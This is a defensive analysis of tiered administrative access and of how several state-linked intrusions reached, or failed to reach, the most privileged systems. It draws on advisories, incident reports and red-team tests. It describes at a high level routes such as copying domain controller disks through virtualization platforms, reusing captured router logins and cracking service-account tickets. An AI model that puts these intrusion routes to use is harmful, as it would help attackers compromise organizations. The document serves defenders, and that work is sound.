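This route bypasses the strongest enforcement in the tiering design. A domain controller can refuse a Tier 0 login from an unlisted machine, but someone can copy the domain controller's disk without logging in to it.

Yoder and colleagues do not describe the victims' administrative controls. If full tiering had covered the virtualization platform, it would have closed the route from the appliance to the domain controller, because the platform would have rejected the captured credentials unless they came from an approved workstation. Tiering would also have to cover password vaults to protect them. At one victim, the operators entered the vault with a server administrator's account, and the evidence suggests that they extracted everything in it. Yoder and colleagues recommend treating vault servers as Tier 0.

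### A supplier's support tool

BeyondTrust, an access-management company, runs a cloud service that lets support staff connect to employees' computers. In December 2024 it told the US Treasury that an intruder had stolen a key that secured this service. The U.S. Treasury Department (2024) wrote to the Senate that the intruder had used the key to override the service's security, access some Treasury employees' workstations remotely and read unclassified documents. The department attributed the attack to a Chinese state operator.

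The intruder accessed more than 400 computers and more than 3,000 files, according to a Treasury report cited in CPA Practice Advisor's *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen’s Computer in Treasury Breach* (2025). The intruder also accessed employees' usernames and passwords but did not get into the department's email or classified systems. One of the computers belonged to Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, and a source told Bloomberg Law (2025) that the intruder opened fewer than 50 files on it.

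The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) quotes the company's finding that an intruder used a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software to get into one of BeyondTrust's cloud accounts. There the intruder obtained a key that worked in the separate account running BeyondTrust's support service, and used it to reset passwords and access 17 customers' instances of the service. Full tiering at BeyondTrust would have kept such a powerful key out of the less trusted account.

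Tiering at the Treasury would have helped much less. The Treasury's administrative controls are unknown, but the stolen documents were on ordinary workstations, which the support service existed to let outsiders access, so no administrator had to log in anywhere. The tiers could have limited what the intruder did next with the stolen passwords. Email stayed out of reach, which is consistent with that, but the evidence would be stronger if the Treasury had said whether the intruder tried to get into it.

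A customer can at least keep such a tool off its dedicated admin workstations. If the tool runs there, the supplier is in effect a Tier 0 administrator, as the owner of the management software was in CISA's tests.

### Routers that carry administrators' logins

*Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory from agencies in thirteen countries, describes a campaign that began by 2021. Chinese state operators took over routers at telecom companies, governments and other organizations, and used the links between providers to get into more networks. Security companies track overlapping activity under several names, the best known being Salt Typhoon.

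The traffic that passes through a router may include the logins of the people who manage the network. The operators recorded these logins, some of which had little or no encryption. A dedicated workstation does not protect a password that can be read in transit. The operators also changed router settings in ways that could send administrators' login attempts to the operators' own server.

In December 2024 Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House, said that one telecom company had a single administrator account with access to more than 100,000 routers, and that the operators had compromised it, Cybersecurity Dive reports. She did not name the company, so the claim rests on her word. She also said many of the victim companies had not kept adequate logs. Their other administrative controls are unknown.

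Tiering the Windows accounts would not have closed this route, since telecom routers usually have their own login system outside Active Directory. Dividing the routers among several accounts would have limited the damage from one stolen account. If the company had used 50 accounts with 2,000 routers each, an intruder with one password would have controlled 2 percent of the network. But an intruder who controls a busy router can capture many passwords. After 20 logins, spread at random across the accounts, the intruder would on average have the passwords to about 17 of the 50 accounts, and so control about a third of the network.

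For that reason, the advisory from the NSA, CISA, FBI and their partners goes beyond splitting accounts. It recommends managing routers only through an isolated network that accepts connections from approved workstations and jump servers. It also recommends that administrators log in with cryptographic keys instead of passwords, so that an attacker who records a login can't reuse it. Together these measures amount to tiering for routers, and they would have closed most of the route from a captured login to the next router.

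They would not necessarily have protected the first router. The agencies had seen the operators exploit only publicly known flaws, one of which dates from 2018, so prompt updates would have stopped those attacks. But the agencies also say they have a critical gap in their knowledge of how the operators got in, so the operators may have used routes nobody has seen. When Neuberger asked British officials whether their rules would have prevented the attack, they replied that they would have found and contained it faster, according to California Insider.

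### Cloud management features

In May 2026, Microsoft described an attack in which a group called Storm-2949 stole data from one organization, largely by using the organization's own cloud management features. Microsoft's account does not attribute the group to a government, so the case shows that this route can work but is not evidence of how state operators behave.

The group tricked employees, including IT staff and senior leaders, into approving login prompts, probably while posing as technical support. It then reset their passwords and registered its own device for future logins. Some of the stolen accounts had extensive rights over the organization's cloud servers and databases.

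Limited permissions stopped the group several times. It could not add its own credentials to an application because the account it used lacked the right. It took over several minor web applications but could not get from them into the main one. A virtual machine it controlled had no permission to read the organization's store of passwords and keys. However, one of the stolen user accounts owned such a store. Within four minutes the group had changed the store's access settings and read dozens of secrets, apparently including the credentials for the main application.

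The original Tier 0, built around domain controllers, would not have included this store, but Microsoft's newer "control plane" can. If the organization had allowed the owner's rights to be used only from a dedicated workstation, the cloud service should have blocked the group's own device. The group was able to avoid administrators' workstations only because no such rule was in place. The rule would not have protected the thousands of files that the group downloaded through employees' ordinary accounts.

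### What a wider Tier 0 would close

The table assumes that each organization had recognized the trusted system in time and applied tiering to it in full.

| Case | Known administrative controls | Route that would close | Route that would stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds customers, 2020 | Mostly unknown | Orion server to token-signing secret, if Orion lost its rights over Tier 0 | The supplier's malicious update |
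| MITRE, 2024 | Multi-factor login; otherwise unknown | Appliance to virtualization platform | Unknown flaws in the appliance |
| BRICKSTORM victims, reported 2025 | Unknown | Captured logins to virtualization platform and password vaults | Unknown flaws in appliances |
| US Treasury, 2024 | Unknown | At most, workstations to more important systems | Supplier to ordinary workstations |
| Salt Typhoon's telecom victims | One account for over 100,000 routers at one company; otherwise unknown | Captured logins to other routers | Flaws in the routers themselves |
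| Storm-2949's victim, 2026 | Limited permissions on some accounts, broad rights on others | Tricked employee to the store of secrets | Files that ordinary accounts can open |

The rows are not independent evidence. The same group probably carried out the MITRE and BRICKSTORM intrusions. The Hacker News names Silk Typhoon as the Treasury's intruder, and other researchers have also used that name for the BRICKSTORM group, although Google treats the two as separate. The cases show that these routes exist, but counting them would not show how often state operators choose each one.

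Most of the entries in the last column have nothing to do with how an organization arranges its administrators' accounts. An unknown flaw may let an intruder take over a system without using any account. In the MITRE case the flaw was in an appliance at the edge of the network, but the same can happen inside Tier 0. In 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a group with notable overlaps with the BRICKSTORM operators had exploited an unknown flaw in Dell RecoverPoint, a product that copies virtual machines for recovery after a failure. RecoverPoint belongs in Tier 0 if it copies domain controllers. A company could have put it there, given the administrators who manage it dedicated workstations, and still lost control of it.

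Network isolation can help where account restrictions cannot, because an intruder has to reach a flaw to use it. Isolation protects a recovery product more than a domain controller, because the recovery product needs to communicate with only a few other machines, while the domain controller has to accept login requests from every computer in the domain.

The other way to reduce the risk is to have fewer such products. Suppose a state operator has a 2 percent chance each year of holding a usable unknown flaw in any given product that can control the domain. With 25 such products, the operator has a 40 percent chance of holding at least one. If the company had recognized only five of them as Tier 0, it would have estimated its risk at 10 percent. Adding the other 20 to the list corrects the estimate but leaves the risk from unknown flaws at 40 percent. If the company removes domain rights from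 15 products, the risk falls to 18 percent.

### The argument over how wide Tier 0 must be

Keeping Tier 0 narrow makes good practical sense because every extra administrator is another person who may break the rules. If each one exposes a credential once a year, going from six administrators to 40 raises the number of exposures from six a year to 40. Loder warns of the extreme case, in which some organizations may find that everything they own is in Tier 0.

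But a system left off the list keeps whatever control it has over the domain, so an organization that wants a small Tier 0 has to cut dependencies. The invented manufacturer could run its three domain controllers on two small, separate servers managed by the six domain administrators. The main virtualization platform and its two engineers would then no longer control the domain. McWhirt, Dhake and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Preparation and Hardening Against Destructive Attacks*, recommend the same approach for industrial networks. The backup servers, antivirus, jump servers and virtualization that a factory's equipment depends on should be separate from those of the office network, so that an intruder cannot use a shared system to cross from one network to the other.

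Cutting dependencies does not answer the objection that supporters can widen Tier 0 after every breach. Official advice does grow this way. McWhirt and colleagues published their guide on March 6, 2026. A week later, in the same month as the attack on Stryker, they added advice on the misuse of device-management platforms.

One way to test the objection is to apply an early definition, unchanged, to later cases. Loder's 2017 article suits this test because it is specific and predates all the intrusions in the table. His definition already included virtualization platforms and management software, so it covers the BRICKSTORM operators' copying of domain controllers and, where Orion had rights over Tier 0, the SolarWinds intrusions. The same rule covers a vault that holds a domain administrator's password, since whoever controls the vault can control the domain. Supporters therefore did not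 have to change the definition to explain these cases.

The federation server fits less well, because it controls access to the cloud and not necessarily the domain controllers. Routers and the cloud store of secrets were clearly outside a definition built around Active Directory. Extending the model to all three is a new claim, which only later cases can test. The Treasury case shows a limit to extending it further, because the support service had power over ordinary workstations. A Tier 0 wide enough to include the service on those grounds would also have to include the workstations, leaving no lower tier.

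The objection is therefore right about cloud services and routers but mostly wrong about the platforms and software that control a domain. Suppose a company had listed its virtualization platform in Tier 0 and enforced the login rules on it before an intrusion. If an operator still used captured credentials to copy a domain controller, without an unknown flaw or an unlisted system, that would refute the model for such platforms. Investigators could identify such a case if they reported which systems each victim had treated as Tier 0, but the public reports on MITRE and BRICKSTORM do not include this information.

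Anyone deciding how much to rely on tiering should count an intrusion through an unknown flaw as a loss, even though the intrusion may not refute the design, just as they would count a failure of implementation.

An organization can run the same test on itself. It dates its Tier 0 list, and whenever investigators report a new state campaign, it checks whether the list already included its equivalent of the exploited system. If three of the next ten campaigns use a system that should have been on the list but wasn't, the list is probably missing other systems too.

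## Checking where separation held and what detection added

The technology companies Cloudflare and TeamViewer have said that state operators got into their networks but not into their most important systems. Such accounts are rare. Tiering, hardware login keys, network separation and early discovery could each explain why an intruder got no further, so crediting any one of them requires knowing what the intruder tried and what stopped it.

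### Cloudflare, November 2023

Cloudflare runs a global network that carries and protects other companies' web traffic. In October 2023 an intruder broke into Okta, which supplied Cloudflare's login system, and stole a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the company meant to replace all of them but missed four, which belonged to software rather than people and which it wrongly believed were unused.

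An intruder began trying the four credentials on November 14. Cloudflare believes the intruder was a state operator who wanted lasting access to its global network. The credentials gave the intruder access to the company's internal wiki, bug database and source code system. The intruder searched the wiki for information about remote access and passwords. It also copied 76 of the company's 11,904 code repositories onto a server it controlled. Almost all of the 76 concerned matters such as backups, logins and management of the global network. Cloudflare could not confirm that the copies left the company but treated them as stolen.

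Cloudflare counts the systems that held all this as production systems, so the intruder did reach production. But neither the company nor the outside investigators it hired found any sign that the intruder accessed the global network, customer databases or encryption keys.

This case is more informative than most because the intruder tried to get further. It tried to log in to Cloudflare's Okta account and customer control panel, and was denied access to both. It also failed to get into the systems that handle network configuration, software builds and releases. At a data center in São Paulo that was not yet in use, Cloudflare had failed to enforce a network rule that should have kept the intruder away from a management server. The intruder tried to get into that server but was still denied access.

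Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and hardware login keys, but they do not say which of these stopped which attempt, and they do not mention tiering or dedicated admin workstations. The hardware keys probably mattered most where the intruder needed an employee's login, since a stolen password is not enough there. The keys could not protect the four stolen credentials, because those were used by software, which logs in without a person to present a key. Network separation may also have helped. One of the credentials opened a cloud environment that had no access to the global network, though Cloudflare does not report any attempt to cross between the two.

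The security team did not detect the intruder until November 23, when the intruder added one of the stolen accounts to an administrator group. An automated alert reached the team two minutes later, and staff disabled the account within another 35 minutes. However, the intruder had installed other means of access and remained active for almost 19 hours after the alert.

Cloudflare's logs recorded the refused logins on November 14, but the first alert it reports came on November 23, so the barriers had to hold for nine days with nobody watching the intruder. If someone had investigated the refusals on the first day, the intruder might not have had time to copy any code. Still, nine days is short compared with the median of 122 days in Mandiant's espionage cases, and discovery probably kept the intruder from using what it had learned about the network.

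The intruders were unable to get from the stolen credentials to Cloudflare's global network and were then detected. Even so, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, reinstalled every machine in its global network and sent the São Paulo equipment back to its manufacturers for inspection. This work was the company's highest priority for more than a month. Cloudflare sells the kind of controls it credits, so its account should be treated with caution, although the outside investigators found nothing that it had missed.

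Such barriers do little to protect data stored elsewhere. In a later theft, in 2025, an intruder copied the text of support cases from Cloudflare's account with Salesforce, a supplier of customer-management software. Because the data was in Salesforce's system, the intruder could take it without crossing any boundary inside Cloudflare's own network. Hundreds of other companies were also targets, and the theft may have had nothing to do with a state.

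### TeamViewer, June 2024

TeamViewer makes software for controlling computers remotely, so an intruder who took over its product might be able to reach its customers' machines. In June 2024 the company announced that it had detected an intrusion into its corporate network through an ordinary employee's account. It attributed the intrusion to Midnight Blizzard, the group that had read Microsoft executives' email a few months earlier.

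TeamViewer said the group copied employees' names, contact details and encrypted passwords. The company found no evidence that the group had reached its product systems or customer data, and cited its strict separation of corporate servers, networks and accounts from those used for the product.

This is weaker evidence than Cloudflare's because TeamViewer did not describe any attempt to cross that boundary. The separation may have stopped the group, but early discovery could just as well explain the outcome, since staff may have removed the group while it was still collecting employees' passwords. The boundary therefore does not get a coverage grade.

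### Two organizations, similar attacks

CISA's red team ran something closer to an experiment by attacking two organizations at the same time with similar methods. The agency published the results in August 2026 as *A Tale of Two SOCs* (advisory AA26-237A). A SOC, or security operations center, is the team that watches an organization's systems for intruders. CISA calls the targets Organization A, which is in the government services sector, and Organization B, a water utility.

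At Organization A, the red team found a web application that still had its default passwords and used it to send phishing emails from an internal address. The emails gave it access to four workstations. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), the team then took control of the domain through a badly configured certificate service that let ordinary users obtain credentials in other people's names. It then used passwords and keys that the organization had stored unprotected to reach three sensitive business systems.

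Organization A noticed none of this, although its software had raised alerts. Thousands of false alarms, many rated more severe, hid the real ones. The organization had several security centers with different tools, and none could see what the others saw. One real alert came from a server that ran management software. The staff could not find out who owned the server, so they dismissed the alert as false.

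*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the testers also read the security staff's email and saw low- and medium-severity alerts arrive without any effective response. According to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026), the testers recorded keystrokes and took screenshots on the staff's workstations. A real intruder with that access could learn which actions trigger an alert and avoid them.

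At Organization B, three employees clicked on malicious links. Each click led to a medium-severity alert, and staff isolated the three workstations after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). This cut off the red team's initial access. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, attributes this success to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act fast, rather than to a bigger budget.

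To continue the test, utility staff who knew about it gave the team access by running its software on an internal computer, under an ordinary account without administrator rights. From there the team found a readable password in a file on a management software server. The password was for a service account with extensive rights over a domain controller, and the team used it to take control of the domain.

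That service account was a Tier 0 account under the clean source principle, and its password was on a server that ordinary users could read. Tiering therefore did not cover this route, whatever the utility had done elsewhere. After the two tests, CISA advised protecting such management software as strictly as domain controllers.

### What fast detection was worth

Commentators drew opposite lessons from the comparison. Paganini attributes the difference between the two outcomes entirely to detection and response. Trout's *A Water Utility Caught CISA's Red Team in Two Minutes* argues that the utility's weak point was access rather than detection. Trout sells access controls for industrial networks, but it gives the most detailed account of the utility's test.

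Each is right about a different part of the test. Before the leg-up, detection decided the outcome. Employees at both organizations fell for similar emails, but only the organization with alert staff removed the intruder. After the leg-up, the team took control of the utility's domain much as it had at Organization A, because the utility's internal separation was poor. This shows what could have happened if staff had missed one compromised workstation, but it isn't evidence that an outsider would have succeeded.

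A state operator can also keep sending phishing emails. If staff cut off nine in ten intrusions before the intruder can use them, there is still a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten successful phishing attempts survives (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The real figure may be lower because repeated attempts put staff on guard, but a company that relies on detection alone has to stop almost every intrusion. Even an intrusion that staff cut off can be useful to the attacker. At the utility, the red team used one workstation to copy a complete list of the domain's users, groups and computers, and the relationships between them, before staff isolated it.

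Trout counts five controls that worked at the utility but says only multi-factor login prevented anything. This understates the importance of isolating the three workstations, which ended the original attack. The table sorts the main barriers by the same outcomes as the other cases.

| Barrier at the utility | What the team tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of employees' workstations | Get in through three phished employees | Exposed, then cut off |
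| Limits on who can control a domain controller | Use a service account with excessive rights | Not stopped |
| Password on the jump server | Log in with a password from another service | Not stopped |
| Monitoring and blocked internet access on the jump server | Install remote-control software | Exposed, then confined |
| Alerts on the account that links the domain to the cloud | Log in with its stolen password | Exposed, then blocked |
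| Multi-factor login for cloud accounts | Sign in as employees | Prevented wherever it was switched on |

The team got around the last of these barriers through a cloud application that could read and send email for every user. After taking over the disabled account that owned the application, the team could read any employee's mail from the public internet.

### The utility's jump server

The jump server was the only way from the utility's office network to the network that controls its equipment. The red team learned of the server from the name of a saved connection file on an office workstation. It logged in with a file-transfer service's password and did not need a second factor. CISA says the team could then see the control network.

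The team then ran its remote-control software on the jump server. The software tried to contact the team's own computers, but the jump server blocked outgoing internet connections. Running the software also set off an alert, and defenders quarantined the machine. The team never entered the control systems. Paganini writes that the software could not run at all, but Trout's version, in which it ran, is more likely because it explains the alert.

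The block on outgoing connections helped, but perhaps less than it first appears, because the team had logged in from inside the office network and that login did not need an internet connection from the jump server. Quarantine ended the team's access. A more careful intruder might have kept using the existing login and never run the software that led to the team's detection.

CISA (2025) had already advised operators to reach control systems only through hardened jump servers that are isolated from office networks and require phishing-resistant multi-factor login. The utility's jump server was not isolated from the office network and did not require that kind of login. If it had met both conditions, the reused password would not have been enough to get in, and the utility would not have had to depend on staff seeing the alert in time.

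### Making misuse visible

Separation can also make monitoring much easier. At the invented manufacturer, six domain administrators log in to ordinary computers 900 times in 30 working days. If an intruder uses an administrator's stolen password on one more laptop, that login looks like the other 900.

Now the company allows its Tier 0 accounts to log in from only ten machines. A login attempt from any other machine raises an alarm, because there is no legitimate reason for it. The six administrators will still make mistakes. If each breaks the rule once a year, the company gets six false alarms, and a single attempt by an intruder brings the total to seven. The staff can investigate all seven, perhaps by phoning the administrator.

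Organization A, by contrast, had more alerts than its staff could investigate. If they received 3,000 false alarms in a month and had time to check 300 alerts chosen at random, they would have had about a 10 percent chance of examining any particular real alert. Their actual chance was probably lower because staff tend to start with the alerts rated most severe, and many of the false alarms were rated above the real ones.

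The alarm is valuable even if it doesn't block logins. Some organizations cannot refuse logins from unlisted machines right away because old software might stop working, but they can start by recording and investigating each one. Each such login is either a broken rule, an intruder or a system that should have been on the Tier 0 list. Finding missing systems is useful because it is hard to list everything that controls a domain controller.

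A Tier 0 list also helps staff interpret alerts. At Organization A, a server that controlled many other computers raised an alert, and nobody knew who owned the server. If the organization had put its management software in Tier 0, the server would have had a named owner, and its alerts would have ranked above almost everything else.

### Refusals that nobody reads

A barrier can stop an intruder without alerting defenders. In CISA's 2022 test of an infrastructure operator, a multi-factor authentication prompt kept the red team out of one sensitive business system. Yet CISA (2023) found that the operator detected nothing throughout the assessment, even when the team tried to provoke a response. At the federal agency tested in 2023, CISA's team also went unnoticed for the whole first phase. In a real intrusion at another federal agency, where staff did not continuously review their alerts,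 CISA found that the intruder had gone undetected for three weeks.

The earlier example of a company with four routes to its domain controllers illustrates why reviewing refused logins matters. When the operator tried the closed route first and defenders caught one failed attempt in five, the operator succeeded 45 percent of the time. If defenders catch four in five of the refused logins on that route, and nothing else changes, the operator succeeds only 11 percent of the time. The improved detection does not affect an operator who knows to skip the closed route.

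The 11 percent figure holds only if the operator cannot see the alarm and react to it. At Organization A the testers were reading the security staff's email, and Midnight Blizzard read the email of Microsoft's security staff. An organization that relies on Tier 0 alarms should therefore send them somewhere that an intruder who controls the domain or the email system cannot read, and protect the responders' computers.

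Speed matters more than it used to. CISA reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that by November 2026 intruders were using AI agents to automate parts of their attacks, and that it had responded to numerous such incidents in the United States. According to CISA, the techniques are unchanged, but the new tools let intruders work faster and try more paths. If an automated intruder works ten times as fast as a human one, staff who need 20 minutes to isolate a computer give it time to do what would take a person more than three hours. A domain controller that refuses a login does so immediately, however fast the intruder is, which gives defenders time to respond to the alarm.

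### Accounts that belong to software

An approved list suits software accounts especially well. A program usually runs on the same few machines for years, so a login from anywhere else is suspicious, whereas an administrator may have a good reason to work from a new place. Software accounts also most need such a list, because they generally cannot use multi-factor login. The four credentials that let the intruder into Cloudflare belonged to software, as did the account that gave CISA's team control of the utility's domain.

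In Microsoft's cloud, Conditional Access for workload identities can restrict an application's account based on location or signs of risk. Neither Organization A nor Organization B used it. CISA's red team has never seen an organization use it in any assessment, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026). Even perfect monitoring of human administrators could miss a stolen application account that can read everyone's email.

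### An intruder on one of the ten machines

The alarm depends on where a login comes from, so it does not go off if the intruder is already on one of the ten approved machines. In the assessment published in November 2024, CISA's red team controlled dedicated admin workstations for several weeks. From such a machine, an intruder can wait for the administrator to log in and act within the same session. The domain controller then records the expected account on an approved computer at a normal time of day.

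The alarm also misses attacks that don't require a Tier 0 login from a machine other than the ten dedicated workstations. For example, the operators in the BRICKSTORM campaign copied domain controllers' disks through the virtualization platform, and Storm-0558 forged tokens with a valid signature.

Defenders can still look at what an account does. They can flag one that copies every password in the domain, which administrators seldom need to do, and the State Department caught Storm-0558 with a rule about unusual access to mailboxes. Such rules work whatever machine the intruder uses, but they raise more false alarms because administrators often do unusual things for good reasons. Suppose the six administrators together perform 300 actions a day, and a rule wrongly flags 1 percent of them. That is three false alarms a day, or 750 in a year of 250 working days, compared with six from the list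 of approved machines.

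## What state operators and government agencies advise

Most of the evidence on what slows state operators comes from victims, investigators and testers, but one state operator has also described it in public. Rob Joyce was chief of Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks, when he gave the conference talk *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* in January 2016 (Joyce, 2016). He set out to explain which practices most frustrate intruders. He had earlier been deputy director of the NSA's defensive branch, and later sat on the board that reviewed the theft of Microsoft's signing key.

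### What Joyce said would frustrate his unit

Joyce described much the same attack that tiering is meant to block. Once his unit had a foothold, one of its main tactics was to gain more privileges, especially those of a domain administrator, according to TechBeacon. His operators liked to find administrators' credentials stored on a system, and they reused stolen password hashes to move between computers. One of the world's most capable state units therefore relied on credential theft, as criminals do.

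Simple mistakes often gave the unit its access. In The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016), Joyce's examples were administrator credentials left in scripts, networks with no internal divisions, and log warnings that nobody noticed. He also said that NSA testers had sometimes returned to a network two years after reporting its weaknesses and found them still there.

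Joyce's strongest support for separating systems was his complaint, reported in Ferran (2016), *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit*, that little frustrated his operators more than being inside a network, knowing where their target was and having no path to it. An intruder confined to a lower level is in that position. Joyce did not say how often this happened or how long his operators kept trying. He said of the first break-in that they would "poke and poke and wait and wait until we get in."

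Joyce spoke even more strongly about monitoring. Endace (2017), a company that sells network recorders, quotes him as saying that one of his "worst nightmares" as an attacker was an out-of-band network tap, which copies all traffic to a separate system that an intruder on the network cannot easily see or alter. He added that someone has to be paying attention to it, which is what Organization A lacked. His remark also supports sending Tier 0 alarms somewhere an intruder who controls the domain can't read them.

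eWeek reports that Joyce also advised two-factor logins, set methods for reaching a network's resources, and monitoring for unusual use of credentials. He said a network should not rely on its users to make the right decisions, because even experts sometimes get it wrong. SensePost's tester gives the same reason for enforcing tiering with technical controls.

Joyce recommended several of the ideas behind tiered administration and dedicated workstations, such as limited privileges and divided networks, but press accounts of the talk do not mention either measure. It is reasonable to infer that the full design would have annoyed his unit, but he did not say so.

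### What he had reason to leave out

Joyce's unit was still breaking into targets, so he was unlikely to name a defense that would have kept it out. Hackett (2016), in *NSA Top Hacker*, notes that Joyce did not mention packet injection, one of the unit's known techniques, which inserts forged data into ordinary internet traffic. The question session might have filled some gaps, but the published video omits it (Markman, *Fast-Forward*).

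The security writer Bruce Schneier (2016), in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, guesses that the NSA gave this advice because it thinks its own methods are too sophisticated to be slowed much by it, while Chinese and Russian operators will have a harder time. He adds that the NSA may simply want people to believe this. If his guess is right, the talk is decent evidence about most state operators but poor evidence about the best ones.

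The talk is most credible where others have since found the same thing. CISA's red teams have repeatedly taken control of domains with passwords and keys that someone had left in files, as Joyce said his operators did. Later events give less support to his claim that state operators seldom need previously unknown flaws. He said persistence and focus were enough to get into large corporate networks, and that other ways in were easier and less risky than using such flaws. That may still be true of most intrusions, but state operators have since used previously unknown flaws in MITRE's remote-access appliance and Dell's recovery product.

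### A leaked plan to hunt administrators

In 2012, an NSA official who worked on breaking into foreign routers wrote posts on an internal agency discussion board, including one titled "I hunt sys admins." Edward Snowden leaked the posts, and The Intercept (2014) reported on them. The official explained that administrators were usually "a means to an end," because the real target was a person who used the network and the administrator already had the "keys to the kingdom."

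The official wanted to find administrators' personal webmail or Facebook accounts so that the agency could infect their computers while they used those sites. A dedicated workstation protects well against this plan because nobody reads personal email on it. The agency would instead infect the administrator's everyday computer, which holds no powerful credentials under full tiering.

An operator would still have reason to infect the administrator's everyday computer. The official also hoped to collect network maps, customer lists and business correspondence, which administrators may well keep outside the dedicated machine. At the invented manufacturer, an operator could learn from such documents that two virtualization engineers can control the domain, even though the company left them out of Tier 0. Tiering would protect the administrator's account, but the operator would know how to get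 around it by targeting the engineers.

The posts also suggest that the manufacturer's 36 percent risk figure is too low, because it assumed that the intruder starts on a random computer. An operator who starts on an administrator's own computer doesn't have to wait for an administrator to log on to a compromised one. Dedicated workstations are therefore more valuable against a state than the figure implies, provided that everyone who can control the domain has one.

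The posts are evidence of what one official wanted, which was a master list of the world's administrators. The Intercept gives no success rate and does not report whether any target used a separate machine for administration. It does cite one successful case, in which the NSA's British counterpart, GCHQ, got into the Belgian telecom company Belgacom by targeting its network engineers with the same kind of attack, but it does not describe how Belgacom separated its administrators' work.

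### What the agencies promise

The NSA is also one of the six agencies behind the joint paper on Active Directory, which CISA (2024) announced that September. The paper covers 17 common techniques the agencies have observed and names both criminals seeking money and nation states conducting espionage. Like Joyce, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that intruders sometimes understand a network better than its owner does.

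The agencies say tiering makes many techniques harder and some impossible, but it does not prevent attacks on service account passwords. Active Directory lets any ordinary user request a ticket encrypted with a key derived from a service account's password, which an intruder can then try to crack at leisure. Tiering doesn't remove this permission because services need it to work. The agencies recommend long, random passwords and fewer privileges for such accounts. Tiering can still make a cracked password less useful if the account belongs to Tier 0 and the domain controller accepts it only from listed machines.

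The agencies also say that a sophisticated intruder may stay inside Active Directory for months or years, and that removing one can require resetting every password or rebuilding the whole directory. An organization that keeps an intruder out of Tier 0 may avoid that work even if the intruder compromises many lower-level systems.

According to Australia's separate guidance on secure administration, the Australian Signals Directorate often has to help victims of serious intrusions build a safe administrative environment before cleanup can begin, because an intruder with high privileges can watch the response and adapt to it. The delay gives the intruder more time to spread. A victim that already has dedicated workstations can start the cleanup sooner, provided the intruder has not taken them over too.

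The same guidance says that secure administration can prevent intruders from getting privileged accounts or greatly delay them. It recommends adopting access control and multi-factor login first, then dedicated workstations, and then logging, network separation and jump servers. Joyce would presumably have put monitoring higher. The difference makes sense if the Australian list is for organizations with few people to read the logs, since access control and multi-factor login can block intruders without anyone monitoring them.

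### Australia's highest level and its limits

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system management* (2025), part of the government's security manual, says that a separate environment for administration makes privileged accounts "much harder" to compromise, and that using two physical machines is the most secure arrangement.

The manual also marks which of its controls belong to the Essential Eight, a set of basic defenses with three maturity levels. Even the first level requires organizations to separate administrative environments from ordinary ones and restrict logins between them, but only the third requires dedicated workstations.

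The third level requires jump servers, but no level requires separate administrative systems for domain controllers and ordinary servers, which the manual recommends as an additional control. An organization could therefore reach the top level while its server and domain administrators share a jump server. CISA's red team exploited this gap at the federal agency it tested in 2023, where the two groups occasionally shared one.

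The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) says in its guidance on the levels that even the third and highest "will not stop" attackers who are willing and able to invest enough time, money and effort. That description closely fits state operators, and it is also the kind of elastic phrase that Herley criticizes. The warning is useful against overconfidence, but an organization can't learn from it how much longer an intrusion would take or what it would cost the intruder.

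The manual advises cloud customers to treat their provider's management systems as a separate security domain, because customers usually can't see how the provider runs them. For example, Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins, which customers' own administrative controls could not have stopped.

### British guidance and the advice on routers

*Privileged access workstations*, from the UK's NCSC, introduced a new set of principles for these machines in March 2025. A notice for an NCSC talk, ONE Conference's *Admin Interfaces Under Siege*, describes privileged systems as a core focus of "advanced cyber actors", a state-level threat, but offers help to "reduce the impact of common attacks." A control can do that without stopping an advanced attacker who has other methods.

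Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, says its tiers follow the NCSC's guidance on system administration. It has four tiers, based on how much damage a compromise could do, and requires dedicated workstations only for the top two. Staff who reset passwords are in the lowest tier because a compromise there should have limited impact. Under the clean source principle, the impact is limited only if they cannot reset the password of anyone in a higher tier.

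ETSI, a standards body, has also begun to turn the idea into technical requirements. Its *Privileged Access Workstations* (2025) has a part on how the machines connect to other systems, and another ETSI part covers their design and how to identify high-risk access. Such a specification could help assessors grade coverage consistently, but it would not show whether a compliant workstation keeps out a state operator.

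The thirteen-country advisory on routers, issued in 2025 after the Salt Typhoon intrusions, is the advice that responds most directly to a state campaign. Its measures for protecting administrators' logins counter behavior the agencies had seen from the operators. There is weaker support for its advice on keeping the first router from being compromised, because the agencies are less certain how the operators got in.

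| Guidance | Claimed effect | Threat named | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners on Active Directory, 2024 | Makes many techniques harder and some impossible; makes detection more likely | Criminals and states | Techniques the agencies have observed |
| Australian Signals Directorate on secure administration | Prevents or greatly delays access to privileged accounts; helps recovery | Intruders already on the network | Its own incident cases and the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures |
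| Australian Signals Directorate on system management, 2025 | Makes privileged accounts much harder to compromise | Malicious actors in general | None |
| Australian Signals Directorate on the Essential Eight, 2025 | Top level will not stop an attacker who invests enough | Graded by skill and targeting | The agency's judgment |
| NCSC talk on workstation guidance, in ONE Conference's notice | Reduces the impact of common attacks | Advanced cyber actors | None in the notice |
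| Thirteen-country advisory on routers, 2025 | Limits the reuse of captured logins and access to other routers | Chinese state operators | Observed intrusions, with a gap on how they began |

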